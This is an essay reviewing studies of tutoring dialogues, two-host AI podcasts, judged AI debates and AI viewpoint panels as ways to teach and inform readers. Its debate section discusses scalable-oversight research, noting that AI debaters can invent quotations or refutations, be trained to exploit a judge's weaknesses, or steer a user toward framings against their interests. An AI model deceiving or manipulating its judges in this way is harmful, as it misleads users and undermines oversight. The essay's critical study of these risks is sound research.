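A recorded tutoring session contains questions and mistakes that an ordinary lecture leaves out. If the questions and mistakes are what help people learn, a single speaker could include them in a lecture too.

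*Learning by Watching Tutorial Videos* (Chen, 2022) reviews several relevant experiments. Driscoll and colleagues (2003) had 48 university students listen to a lesson on computers, either as a conversation between a virtual tutor and a virtual student or as a monologue. Those who overheard the conversation wrote more about the topic afterwards. In a second experiment, with 96 students, the conversation worked best when the virtual student asked deep questions, such as those about causes and consequences.

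Craig and colleagues (2006) then put the same deep questions into a monologue. Their 140 students learned about as much from this monologue as from the dialogue with deep questions, and more from either one than from a dialogue without deep questions. Muller and colleagues found a similar pattern for misconceptions. In 2007, physics students learned more from a dialogue that included a student's misconceptions than from a monologue that left them out. In 2008, a monologue that raised the same misconceptions did as well as the dialogue, and both did better than a monologue without them. Lee (2019) matched the questions and misconceptions across dialogue and monologue lessons on programming, and found no significant difference between the formats among 77 undergraduates.

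These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from content that an essay can also include. A monologue that states a common mistake and corrects it is similar to a refutation text, a format also supported by good evidence.

One experiment points the other way. Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues (2011), in *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone*, taught diffusion to 65 eighth-graders. The tutor's monologue also mentioned misconceptions, with phrases like "you might think that". The format made no significant difference to scores on the whole test, but the dialogue group did 0.5 SD better on questions that the lesson had answered directly. Their biggest advantage was on the question of why dye spreads, which the student in the video had wrongly explained by saying that pressure forces the molecules across. Perhaps a mistake is more useful when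 someone sincerely makes it than when a tutor only mentions it. However, the researchers separated out these questions only after finding no overall difference, and only one student appeared in the dialogue.

### Watching alone

People usually read a chatbot's answer alone, so the results for people who watched with a partner may not apply. Chen tested this with 60 students aged 13 to 15 at a rural school in China. The students listened to a lesson on memory, with slides, either as a conversation between Chen and a 12-year-old or as a monologue with the same questions and misconceptions. They then had four minutes to answer questions about the lesson, either with a partner or alone. Afterward, everyone took a test marked out of 150.

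| Average test score | In pairs | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 84.6 | 54.4 |
| Monologue | 59.9 | 61.8 |

After adjusting for scores on an earlier test, students working in pairs scored 1.08 SD higher with the dialogue. Students working alone scored 0.33 SD lower with it, but that difference was not significant.

The dialogue's advantage among students who watched in pairs may be overestimated. The monologue groups took part on one day and the dialogue groups on the next, so the dialogue groups could have heard about the test. Students who watched the dialogue in pairs also spent longer on the final test, and the groups no longer differed significantly once Chen controlled for that time. But if the dialogue made students more motivated, the extra time could be part of its effect.

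The eighth-graders in the diffusion experiment showed the opposite pattern. On the questions the lesson had answered directly, students who watched alone scored 1.0 SD higher with the dialogue, while pairs showed no significant difference. With about 15 students in each group, either experiment's finding about who benefits could be wrong.

The largest study of people watching alone, *Learning from error episodes in dialogue-videos* (Ding, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), found little difference between dialogues and monologues. It followed 217 students for eight weeks of a university physiology course. Each student watched dialogues for four weeks and monologues for the other four. On quiz questions about problems that the student in the video had got wrong, they averaged 81.8 percent after dialogues and 80.1 percent after monologues, not a significant difference.

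Students with higher grades seemed to benefit from the mistakes, scoring 88.1 percent after dialogues and 84.2 after monologues. Students with lower grades scored 75.5 and 76.0. The overall test for whether the effect depended on grades was not significant (p = .129), so this is only weak evidence. A difference is plausible, though, because someone who knows little about a subject may find a wrong answer confusing. In an earlier study of the same kind of course, most students preferred the monologues, mainly because the mistakes in the dialogues confused them.

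Viewers may also remember the mistake and forget the correction. In Chen's experiment, 4 of the 13 students who heard the dialogue alone chose one of its misconceptions as correct on the final test, compared with 1 of the 11 who heard the monologue alone. These numbers are far too small to establish a difference, but designers should include the script's mistakes in any test of what readers learned.

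### From science lessons to contested questions

Most of these experiments used lessons in science or computing, where the tutor knew the answers and could correct a student who said, for example, that pressure pushes the dye across.

*Learning by watching others learn* describes a rare exception, in which six commercial law students discussed an open-ended problem with their lecturer on video. Of the 1,046 students who opened the videos, 195 completed a survey, and on average they said the videos had improved their understanding. But the survey measured only whether students felt they had learned, and there was no comparison group.

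In a dialogue on a contested question, one character can still correct another who gets a fact or a sum wrong. But the script shouldn't treat a character's conclusion as a mistake unless experts have settled the question. For example, if a café owner says that a 25 percent pay rise means a 25 percent price rise, another character can correct her. The script shouldn't have anyone correct her for saying that the minimum wage should stay where it is, because that question has no settled answer.

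### Two-host podcasts

The most familiar dialogues written by AI are podcasts with two hosts. Google's NotebookLM, for example, turns uploaded documents into a conversation in minutes.

*PAIGE* (Do, Bin Shafqat and colleagues, 2024) compared AI podcasts with textbook chapters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outlined each podcast, wrote a script for a host and an expert, and checked the script against the chapter until it found no errors. Some podcasts were the same for everyone, while others used examples from the listener's degree subject and interests. In the study, 180 American college students spent about 11 minutes on a podcast or a chapter, then answered ten questions.

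| Average score out of 10 | Textbook | General podcast | Personalised podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 5.95 | 5.85 | 7.30 |
| Psychology | 4.80 | 4.75 | 5.70 |
| Government | 7.15 | 6.10 | 6.70 |

The general podcast did not beat the textbook in any subject. The personalised one did significantly better than both in philosophy, but not in the other subjects. Do and colleagues suggest that philosophy is easier to connect to people's interests, since some students found the connections in the government podcast irrelevant. But the evidence that the subjects differed is weaker than they report, because their test statistic implies a p-value of about .06, not below .01 as stated. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 SD or more.

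Students rated both podcasts about 0.7 points more appealing than the textbook on a seven-point scale, but how much they liked the format didn't predict their scores. One student said the podcast "made me feel like I was part of a conversation".

The experiment compared two-voice audio with written text and had no single-speaker audio, so it can't show what the second voice added. The personalised examples could also appear in an essay.

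Menon, Cherney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-guided Reflection on Learning Outcomes*, tested adding reflection questions to a podcast. The podcast had only one host, whom listeners could interrupt with questions. In one version, the host stopped after each section to ask for the most important thing the listener had learned, and continued only when the answer showed some understanding. The 36 students scored 5.89 out of 10 with these questions and 6.50 without them, but the difference was not significant. They rated the version with questions as less appealing, by 0.75 SD. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, but it suggests that interrupting a script to question the reader makes it less appealing.

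The newest work has tested podcasts in real courses. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university. In one half of the course, students received NotebookLM podcasts, study guides and lists of common questions, all checked by a tutor. Their exam marks for that half were 2.34 points (out of 50) higher than the trend in the other half would predict. About three-quarters of this gain came from the weakest fifth of students.

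But marks in the half with the podcasts rose by only 0.73, which was not significant. Most of the estimated gain comes from a fall of 1.61 in the other half. Students may have moved some revision time to the half with new materials, although Dang and Nguyen found no clear sign of this. The podcasts also came with quizzes and written guides, which may have helped more than the podcasts did. Rezvani (2026) found a much larger gain, about 1.5 SD, in an American business course, but it compared one semester with another, so that gain also includes the effect of anything else that changed between them.

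None of these three podcast experiments compares two voices with one. The research on recorded tutoring sessions does, and it gives little reason to expect a second voice to help much when someone listens alone. A podcast may still be worth making for people who would listen to one on a bus but wouldn't finish an essay.

The tutor in the economics course found the first drafts of the scripts usable but not good enough to release, and corrected vague passages and examples that didn't suit the course. Each week's materials took about half an hour to prepare, most of it spent checking.

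### An interlocutor who only agrees

In a published excerpt from one of the general podcasts, the expert explains that food and sleep are rewarding in themselves, while money is rewarding because of what it buys. The host asks what the difference is, says "Got it" and suggests money as an example, and the expert says yes. The first question helps listeners know what to listen for. After that, the host doesn't misunderstand or doubt anything, so the conversation is a short lecture divided between two people.

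This does little harm in an introduction to psychology. On a contested question it could mislead, because listeners hear the host accept each claim and may take that as independent support, even though the same model wrote both parts.

A quick test is to delete one character's lines. If the other character's lines still make a complete explanation, the script should probably be an essay.

### An opponent written to lose

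The opposite problem is a character who makes weak objections. Suppose a restaurant owner says that a higher minimum wage will close every restaurant in the state, and an economist points out that most restaurants stayed open after the last increase. The reader may conclude that opponents of the policy have no better argument. An essay can also attack a weak argument, but a script makes it look as if an actual opponent had no answer.

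Hume's Pamphilus similarly worried about dialogues that turn into "Pedagogue and Pupil". Models may be especially prone to writing these when they are given the conclusion the script should reach. One remedy is to have the model write the opponent's case first, in a separate conversation that doesn't include that conclusion. Another is to show the opponent's lines to people who hold that view and ask whether they would say the same.

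### Watching a character give in

Readers may also change their minds because a character does, whether or not the character had a good reason. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested this with 480 people in Japan. In a text chat, an AI encouraged each participant to eat more regular or more balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent, Yuu, joined the chat as another person to persuade.

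Yuu was sceptical at first. In two groups it gave in at the third of five turns, and in the third group it stayed sceptical to the end. Yuu first had a friendly chat with the participant about another habit, such as exercise, in the group where it stayed sceptical and in one of the groups where it gave in. All participants rated their eating habits beforehand and their intentions afterwards on a five-point scale, and the difference measured attitude change.

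| What Yuu did | Attitude change compared with having no second agent |
|---|---|
| Gave in, after a friendly chat | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Gave in, with no friendly chat | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Held out, after a friendly chat | −0.36 (significant) |

The first two figures follow from the group differences Sasaki and Inaba report. They write in their abstract that attitude change improved significantly when Yuu accepted the persuasion, but this is true only compared with the group where Yuu held out. Neither group that saw Yuu give in changed significantly more than people who talked to the persuader alone. The clearest result is that an agent who holds out makes persuasion less effective.

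Participants did report a sharp rise in their own acceptance at the moment Yuu gave in. But they rated their messages after the conversation, when they already knew what Yuu had done. They had also been less accepting in the first turns than people who had no second agent. Yuu's early doubts may have lowered their acceptance, and its change of mind may only have reversed that effect.

The participants joined in the chat, so the experiment doesn't directly test a script that people only read. Sasaki and Inaba cite earlier research that comes closer. In one study, liking for the topic changed more among people who watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent than among people the robot tried to persuade directly.

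In a script on a contested question, a sceptic who gives in might therefore lead readers to give in too, and one who holds out might make them resist a sound argument. The safest course is to have characters change their minds only about points the script has established, and to say what changed their minds.

### A procedure for writing a script

1. List the facts, arguments and conclusion that the script has to convey, along with how confident the conclusion should be. Do this before inventing any characters.
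2. Choose a mistake that many readers make and that the evidence can settle. Users' own messages are a good place to look. Give the mistake to a character who has an understandable reason for making it.
3. Have another character ask a question that exposes the mistake, and let the first character answer before anyone explains. Correct the mistake within a few lines.
4. Give the first character the best objection to the script's conclusion as well. If the other character has no good reply, they should say so.
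5. Let characters concede only what the conversation has established.
6. State the conclusion and the confidence in it outright, so that readers don't have to infer them from who speaks last.
7. Check each factual line against the list from step 1, and ask people on each side whether the characters represent them fairly.

In the following excerpt, a city is considering raising its minimum wage from $16 to $20. Rosa owns a café, and her sister Elena is an economist. The café's figures and Elena's final estimate are invented.

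> "Pay goes from sixteen dollars to twenty," said Rosa. "That's 25 percent. So my twelve-dollar sandwich has to cost fifteen, and nobody's going to pay fifteen."
>
> "How much of the twelve dollars goes on wages?" asked Elena.
>
> "About four. The rest is mostly rent and ingredients."
>
> "So which part goes up by 25 percent?"
>
> "Just the four. That's one more dollar, so thirteen. But my baker pays minimum wage too, so bread will cost more. And the supermarket sells a factory sandwich for seven. I'd lose customers even at thirteen."
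>
> "You might. The bread would add a bit. And if enough people went to the supermarket, you'd need fewer staff. I can't tell you how many people would go."
>
> "Didn't California try this?"
>
> "Yes, it did with big fast-food chains. One team of economists thinks it eliminated about 3.5 percent of the jobs. Another economist used the same data and got about 0.3 percent. I find the lower figure more convincing, but those were chains, not cafés."
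>
> "So I was wrong about the fifteen dollars, and you don't know if I'll have to let someone go."
>
> "No, I don't know," said Elena. "I'd say there's a one in four chance you will."

Rosa has made an arithmetic mistake, so Elena can correct it without taking a side on the minimum wage. Elena's questions lead Rosa to the right figure, and readers can work it out before she does. Rosa then raises two good objections, and Elena accepts both. By the end, Rosa no longer expects a fifteen-dollar sandwich but still has reason to worry about her staff.

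An essay could make the same points in about half as many words. It could also include the mistake and the question that exposes it, so a scripted dialogue needs a good reason to be longer.

A designer can test whether the dialogue format helps readers by comparing the script with a one-voice version that contains the same questions, mistakes and facts, as Chen did. Each reader should then answer test questions alone, including one about a new case, such as a car wash where wages make up half the price.

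A third version could change only the ending, so that Rosa stops worrying about her staff even though Elena has given her no new evidence. If readers of that version come to support the wage rise more than readers of the original, Rosa's change of mind is persuading them by itself.

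## Having two models argue while the reader judges

In a judged debate, two models defend opposing answers throughout, and the reader decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether judges reach the right answer, sometimes whether they are well calibrated, and hardly ever whether they can explain the arguments afterwards.

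### How a judged debate works

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a procedure that a chatbot could copy:

1. The judge reads a claim, says whether it is true or false, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The program assigns one debater to each side and gives both of them reference sources to cite.
3. Debater A makes its case and debater B makes the opposite one. The judge can then question either of them or point out a problem.
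4. Step 3 repeats until there have been three rounds.
5. The judge gives a final verdict, a new confidence rating and a written reason.

Suppose the claim is that California's $20 wage cut fast-food employment by more than 2 percent. One debater cites the estimate of 3.5 percent, and the other the estimate of 0.3 percent. When the judge asks the first debater what is wrong with the lower estimate, its only objection is that all 32 versions of the analysis come from one economist. The judge's confidence in the claim falls from 70 percent at the start to 40 percent at the end.

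Other researchers have varied the debate format. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judge stop the debate at any point, with a small penalty for each extra round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, added software that marked every quotation matching the source text, so judges could tell real quotations from invented ones.

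Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions the adviser. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, and the judge has to decide whether it is right.

### Why debate might favour the truth

The case for debate is that lying should be harder than refuting a lie. This argument depends on four premises, each of which faces an objection.

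Debate assumes that a false case contains a flaw that the opponent can find. But an argument can be so long and tangled that an honest debater knows something is wrong and can't say where. Debaters with the right answer also sometimes fail to use important evidence, which happened in 46 percent of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed.

The judge must also recognise the flaw once someone points it out. Mathematical proofs that debate works usually treat the human's judgement as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption, so its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Nobody knows these rates for people casually reading about a contested question such as the minimum wage.

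A third premise is that attacks on a true case are less convincing than attacks on a false one, but a debater can invent a refutation as easily as a claim. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct. When they removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate. A reader can likewise check a quoted job-loss figure against its source, but that check won't show whether the study behind it used a sound method.

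Finally, training models to win debates should teach them to tell the truth. But when a chatbot assigns the sides, one debater has to defend the weaker answer, regardless of which answer it would give on its own. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) also cites work in which training taught debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses as well.

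The best evidence for the argument comes from Khan and colleagues' tournament between 20 versions of four LLMs, with one of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, as judge. Models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. However, the questions were about stories that debaters could quote, and the models may just have been bad at lying because companies had trained them to be honest.

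### The early experiments

The first experiments used hard questions about long stories that the judges hadn't read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), people who knew the text wrote convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer. Reading both arguments didn't help the judges choose the right answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

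Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates. Most of their debaters were students from New York University's debating team. Judges reached the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies (p = .04). The debates were shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Judges' confidence was also closer to their accuracy after debates, with an average gap of 0.11 compared with 0.17. They were still overconfident in their surest verdicts, getting 88 percent right when they were at least 95 percent confident.

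When GPT-4 replaced the students, judges were right 78 percent of the time in debates and 80 percent in consultancies, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, and judges of its consultancies were right 87 percent of the time when it did so, compared with 74 percent when it argued for the right answer. It also repeated itself more in debates, where 35 percent of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3 percent for the students.

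By 2024, AI debaters had improved. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy, and 60 percent with no help. They were slightly underconfident after debates, and 94 percent of the verdicts they gave with at least 75 percent confidence were right. Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to accuracy, so a chatbot could probably skip that step if users find it tiresome.

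### Debating claims about COVID-19

People don't have strong opinions about a story they haven't read, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate would also help people who already had views on the subject. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged specific claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants. The analysis covers 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each.

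| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate led by 10 points overall and by 15 points among judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics it led by 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .2). The difference between the two groups wasn't significant either (p = .13), so these results don't show that debate works only for people with mainstream views. The sceptics also started out nearly as accurate as the others on these particular claims, which makes the experiment a weaker test of correcting entrenched mistakes than it seems.

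The calibration results are less impressive than the accuracy results. Judges' Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who knew nothing could score 0.25 by always answering 50 percent, which is slightly worse than the debate average but much better than the consultancy average.

Overconfidence was the main reason. Someone who is right 70.1 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence would score about 0.21. The judges gained something by being surer of some verdicts than others, but they lost more by being too sure in general. The rating scale may have made both scores look worse, though. It ran from 0 to 100, and some judges rated their first answers below 40, probably to mean "not very sure", even though a chosen answer should have a probability of at least 50 percent when there are only two options.

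### A stronger debater and a single verdict

Carro and colleagues used a much more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. The statements in one pair differed on whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice.

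| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = .028), while consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. If the ratings are read as percentages, people were overconfident by about 10 points after a debate and 25 after a consultancy.

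The debate group started below chance and 10 points behind the consultancy group, so some of its 16-point gain may be regression to the mean. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points after the debate, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three groups (324 people), the gain was about 10 points, which would still be worthwhile for 600 words of argument. The final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy is much less certain, because a comparison of groups this size can reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more.

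Talking it over with other people afterwards didn't help. Accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues also came close to testing understanding. They showed 89 more people a debate on one statement, then asked them about a related one. These people were right 58 percent of the time, not significantly better than chance.

### Two advocates against one unreliable one

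| Experiment | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

Debate leads consultancy by about 10 points in four of the five rows. In consultancy, a single adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Researchers chose it to imitate a worst case, in which an AI system has learned to say whatever sounds true. That is reasonable for their purpose, but for someone choosing how a chatbot should answer questions, the results show only that two advocates are better than one unreliable advocate.

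Rahman and colleagues' detailed results allow an estimate of how much this matters. Judges ended up right in about 84 percent of sessions when the consultant was right and about 37 percent when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better consultant, judges would do as well as they did with debate when the consultant was right 70 percent of the time, and would be right about 79 percent of the time when it was right 90 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because people might trust a reliable adviser more, and a model that is honestly mistaken may argue differently from one told to mislead.

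Current models can easily be that reliable on questions of fact. Carro and colleagues also gave their statements to five commercial LLMs, which got 85 to 93 percent right before reading any debate, while the people who read the debates got 58 percent right. On questions like these, users would do far better if the chatbot just told them the answer.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate did better than consultancy because far fewer people gave up a right answer. Debate corrected 35 percent of people who started out wrong, while consultancy corrected 41 percent. Rahman and colleagues found something similar, with no significant difference in how often the two formats corrected mistakes. In their consultancies, judges abandoned a right answer about 85 times, and in about 71 of those cases the consultant was arguing for the wrong one. An essay that doesn't argue for falsehoods wouldn't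 cause most of that damage, so much of debate's advantage might disappear if it were compared with such an essay.

### Experiments that showed both sides

No published experiment with human judges seems to have compared a debate with a balanced essay. Two experiments come fairly close.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used an AI judge and 433 questions about stories. They built up from one consultant to a full debate in steps:

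| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants separately, with the ratings averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from giving the AI judge the case for each side. At most two came from letting the debaters read and answer each other. Debates that ended before anyone could reply worked as well as longer ones. The debaters were small models and may have been poor at rebuttal, and people may benefit more from a good rebuttal than the AI judge did. But if the result holds for people, an essay that gives the best case for each answer should provide most of the benefit.

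*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people and used a more realistic adviser. It gave 192 participants four hard questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could chat with an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. The model's own answers were right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

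Those who read both arguments got 73 percent right, compared with 69 percent for the others and 75 percent for the model alone. The planned tests found no benefit from reading both. Those who did were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory. Their calibration was worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the others deferring more confidently to a model that was usually right. If so, showing both sides makes people less likely to follow a bad answer but less sure of a good one, and whether that helps depends on how often the model is wrong.

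In the missing experiment, researchers would rewrite a set of debates as essays that keep every fact, argument and rebuttal, then randomly assign people to read either the debates or the essays. A third group could read essays that also state the model's conclusion. If each person gives one verdict and about 70 percent are right, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy would take about 1,300 people per group. Asking each person about several claims would reduce that number.

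AI judges are a poor substitute for human ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the same backgrounds and beliefs as their human judges, and the two groups agreed on only 66 percent of debates.

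### How judged debates go wrong

One debater may argue better than the other for reasons unrelated to the truth. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. In an experiment with an answer key, these concessions make debate look better than it is. On an open question, the winner can depend on the model's own opinion while the format looks neutral. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper from Carro's group, describes this problem. As with an essay, people on each side can check whether their debater makes the case well.

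The order of the speeches can matter too. If debater B sees debater A's speech before writing its own, only B can reply within the same round. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges favoured the second speaker. They also showed each debate in both orders. A chatbot can choose the order at random, which makes the format fair on average but doesn't help a particular user who is swayed by whatever comes last. But the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study showed little bias towards either position once they had arguments to read.

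Some questions have no correct side, which is a harder problem. Even for questions about stories, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated about one in ten as completely ambiguous, and judges had to guess which answer the question's author had in mind. When a user asks about the minimum wage, there is no intended answer to guess. Suppose the true loss of fast-food jobs in California was 1.5 percent. In a debate between 3.5 percent and 0.3 percent, the user would have to choose between two wrong answers. Asking the user for an estimate, or for the probability that the loss was above 2 percent, avoids this.

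Debate may also have little to offer when experts disagree, because neither debater knows the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy using AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even a model that has read every study of California's law can't look up which economist is right. But it can correct an opponent who misquotes one of them, so debate suits narrow factual claims better than the dispute as a whole.

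If the dispute is about values, the verdict depends on what the user cares about. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could find this out before committing to an answer, but they warn that a debater could then talk the user into a framing that goes against the user's interests.

Judges can also reward style. Michael and colleagues sorted the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in their human debates by cause, and a verdict could have more than one:

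| Judge's mistake | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| Followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater played to | 29% |
| Stopped after one round | 25% |
| Decided on superficial features of how the honest debater behaved | 13% |
| Gave in to rhetoric and style | 8% |

Inattention was a bigger problem than rhetoric, even among judges competing for a place on a leaderboard. Someone using a chatbot in a spare five minutes will probably miss more. Michael and colleagues recommend making judges wait for at least one reply before deciding, and for another reply if they have just changed their mind. AI debaters don't seem to rely much on charm, at least without training. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the models mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or appealed to emotion.

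A designer could also let the models argue first and show the user only what they can't settle. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a weak judge does better when two advisers try to resolve their disagreement than when they compete, as long as both advisers are reasonably well calibrated. On California's wage, the models might agree on what each study estimated and leave the user to judge why the estimates differ. The user would have less to read and fewer chances to miss something. But if both models make the same mistake, which is likely if they are copies of each other, the user won't see the objection to it.

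## Assembling a panel of viewpoints

People who disagree about a minimum wage often hold four or five positions. A panel can include all of them, whereas a judged debate offers the user only two answers.

### When two sides are too few

Suppose a city is deciding whether to raise its minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour. At least four positions are worth hearing:

| Position | Expected job losses | Who should pay to raise low incomes |
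|---|---|---|
| Raise it to $20 now | Small | Employers and their customers |
| Raise it to $20 over four years | Small, if employers have time to adjust | Employers and their customers |
| Keep $16 and top up low pay through the tax system | Possibly large | Taxpayers |
| Keep $16 and change nothing else | Possibly large | Nobody, because pay is between workers and employers |

A yes-or-no debate would put the last two positions on the same side, even though people who want to use the tax system share a goal with people who want $20. A user who heard only that debate might never learn about the tax option.

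A table like this also helps decide how many speakers to include. If two positions have the same entry in every column, one speaker can represent both. If only two rows are left, a debate is enough. Extra speakers add to the user's reading time. Four speeches of 150 words take about three minutes to read, and a round of replies doubles that.

### Letting users choose the speakers

In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a panel that users could edit. The user enters a question, such as whether humans should colonise space, and GPT-4 proposes speakers with different professions, such as a space scientist and an environmentalist. The user can keep, change or replace them. In each round, every speaker sees everything said so far and gives one argument of up to 200 words.

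The study compared the system with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that shows snippets from web pages in two columns, one for each side. Forty people aged 18 to 34 used each system for four topics, including abortion, universal basic income and corporate tax, while an eye tracker recorded what they read.

In the first version of their paper, Shi and colleagues reported that the panel "more effectively reduces user confirmation bias" (the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs) and weakened people's conviction in their initial views. Their September 2025 reanalysis supports neither claim.

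| | Search engine | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reading time spent on opposing arguments | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| Movement away from the initial view (score weighted by confidence) | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Neither difference was significant. Based on the test statistic for reading time, the panel's true effect is probably between a fall of 6 percentage points and a rise of 2, so a large benefit is unlikely.

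Even these figures overstate how much of their reading time people gave to opposing arguments. Shi and colleagues measured reading time per speaker, but people chose, on average, nearly one more speaker who agreed with them than speakers who disagreed. If someone picks three speakers who agree and two who disagree, and reads each for a minute, this measure gives 50 percent, although only 40 percent of the reading time went to opposing arguments. The researchers also excluded cases where people picked speakers from only one side. This kept the comparison with the two-column search engine fair, but it left out one of the main ways this design can fail, which is that people choose only speakers who agree with them.

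The reanalysis offers tentative evidence that the panel may help people who are especially prone to confirmation bias. People who scored higher for this bias on a questionnaire spent less time on opposing arguments, and the panel seemed to reduce this effect by about 3 percentage points. The reduction was not statistically significant (p = .085), and the evidence was weaker (p = .15) when the measure was how often people's eyes stopped on the text instead of for how long.

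People's average change in support for the proposals differed significantly between the systems (p = .0015), but how far they moved from their own starting point did not. One system may have nudged people towards yes, or towards no, whatever they had believed before. Designers should check any panel for that kind of slant.

In interviews, several participants said they had deliberately balanced their panels or looked for opponents. Some probably had, but the group as a whole tended to choose speakers who agreed with them. It would be safer for the designer to choose the speakers, label where each one stands, and let users add speakers but not remove them. Participants also complained that later rounds repeated earlier ones, so one round of speeches and one of replies is probably enough.

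### Whether simulated voices differ

Choosing the speakers carefully achieves little if the model gives them all the same argument. *Argument Collapse* compared 1,039 short essays by contributors to 195 New York Times debates with essays on the same questions by GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax. Across these debates and a second set of longer pieces from Boston Review, the study collected 23,381 model-written essays.

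When given only the question, the models mostly made the same arguments. Within a Times debate, 65.3 percent of the contributors' main arguments were unique, meaning that nobody else made substantially the same one, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' arguments. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, but others argued that standards of cleanliness vary between cultures, or that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

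The models produced more varied arguments when the researchers told them to make a set of essays as different as possible. The share of main arguments that were unique then ranged from 45 percent (GPT) to 82 percent (Gemini). But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments in the human essays. All five models together produced 74 percent, including 98 percent of the arguments that several contributors had made and 68 percent of those that only one had made. Between 40 and 52 percent of each model's arguments matched nothing in the human essays. Some of these may be good arguments that no contributor made, but a designer can't assume that any real person holds them.

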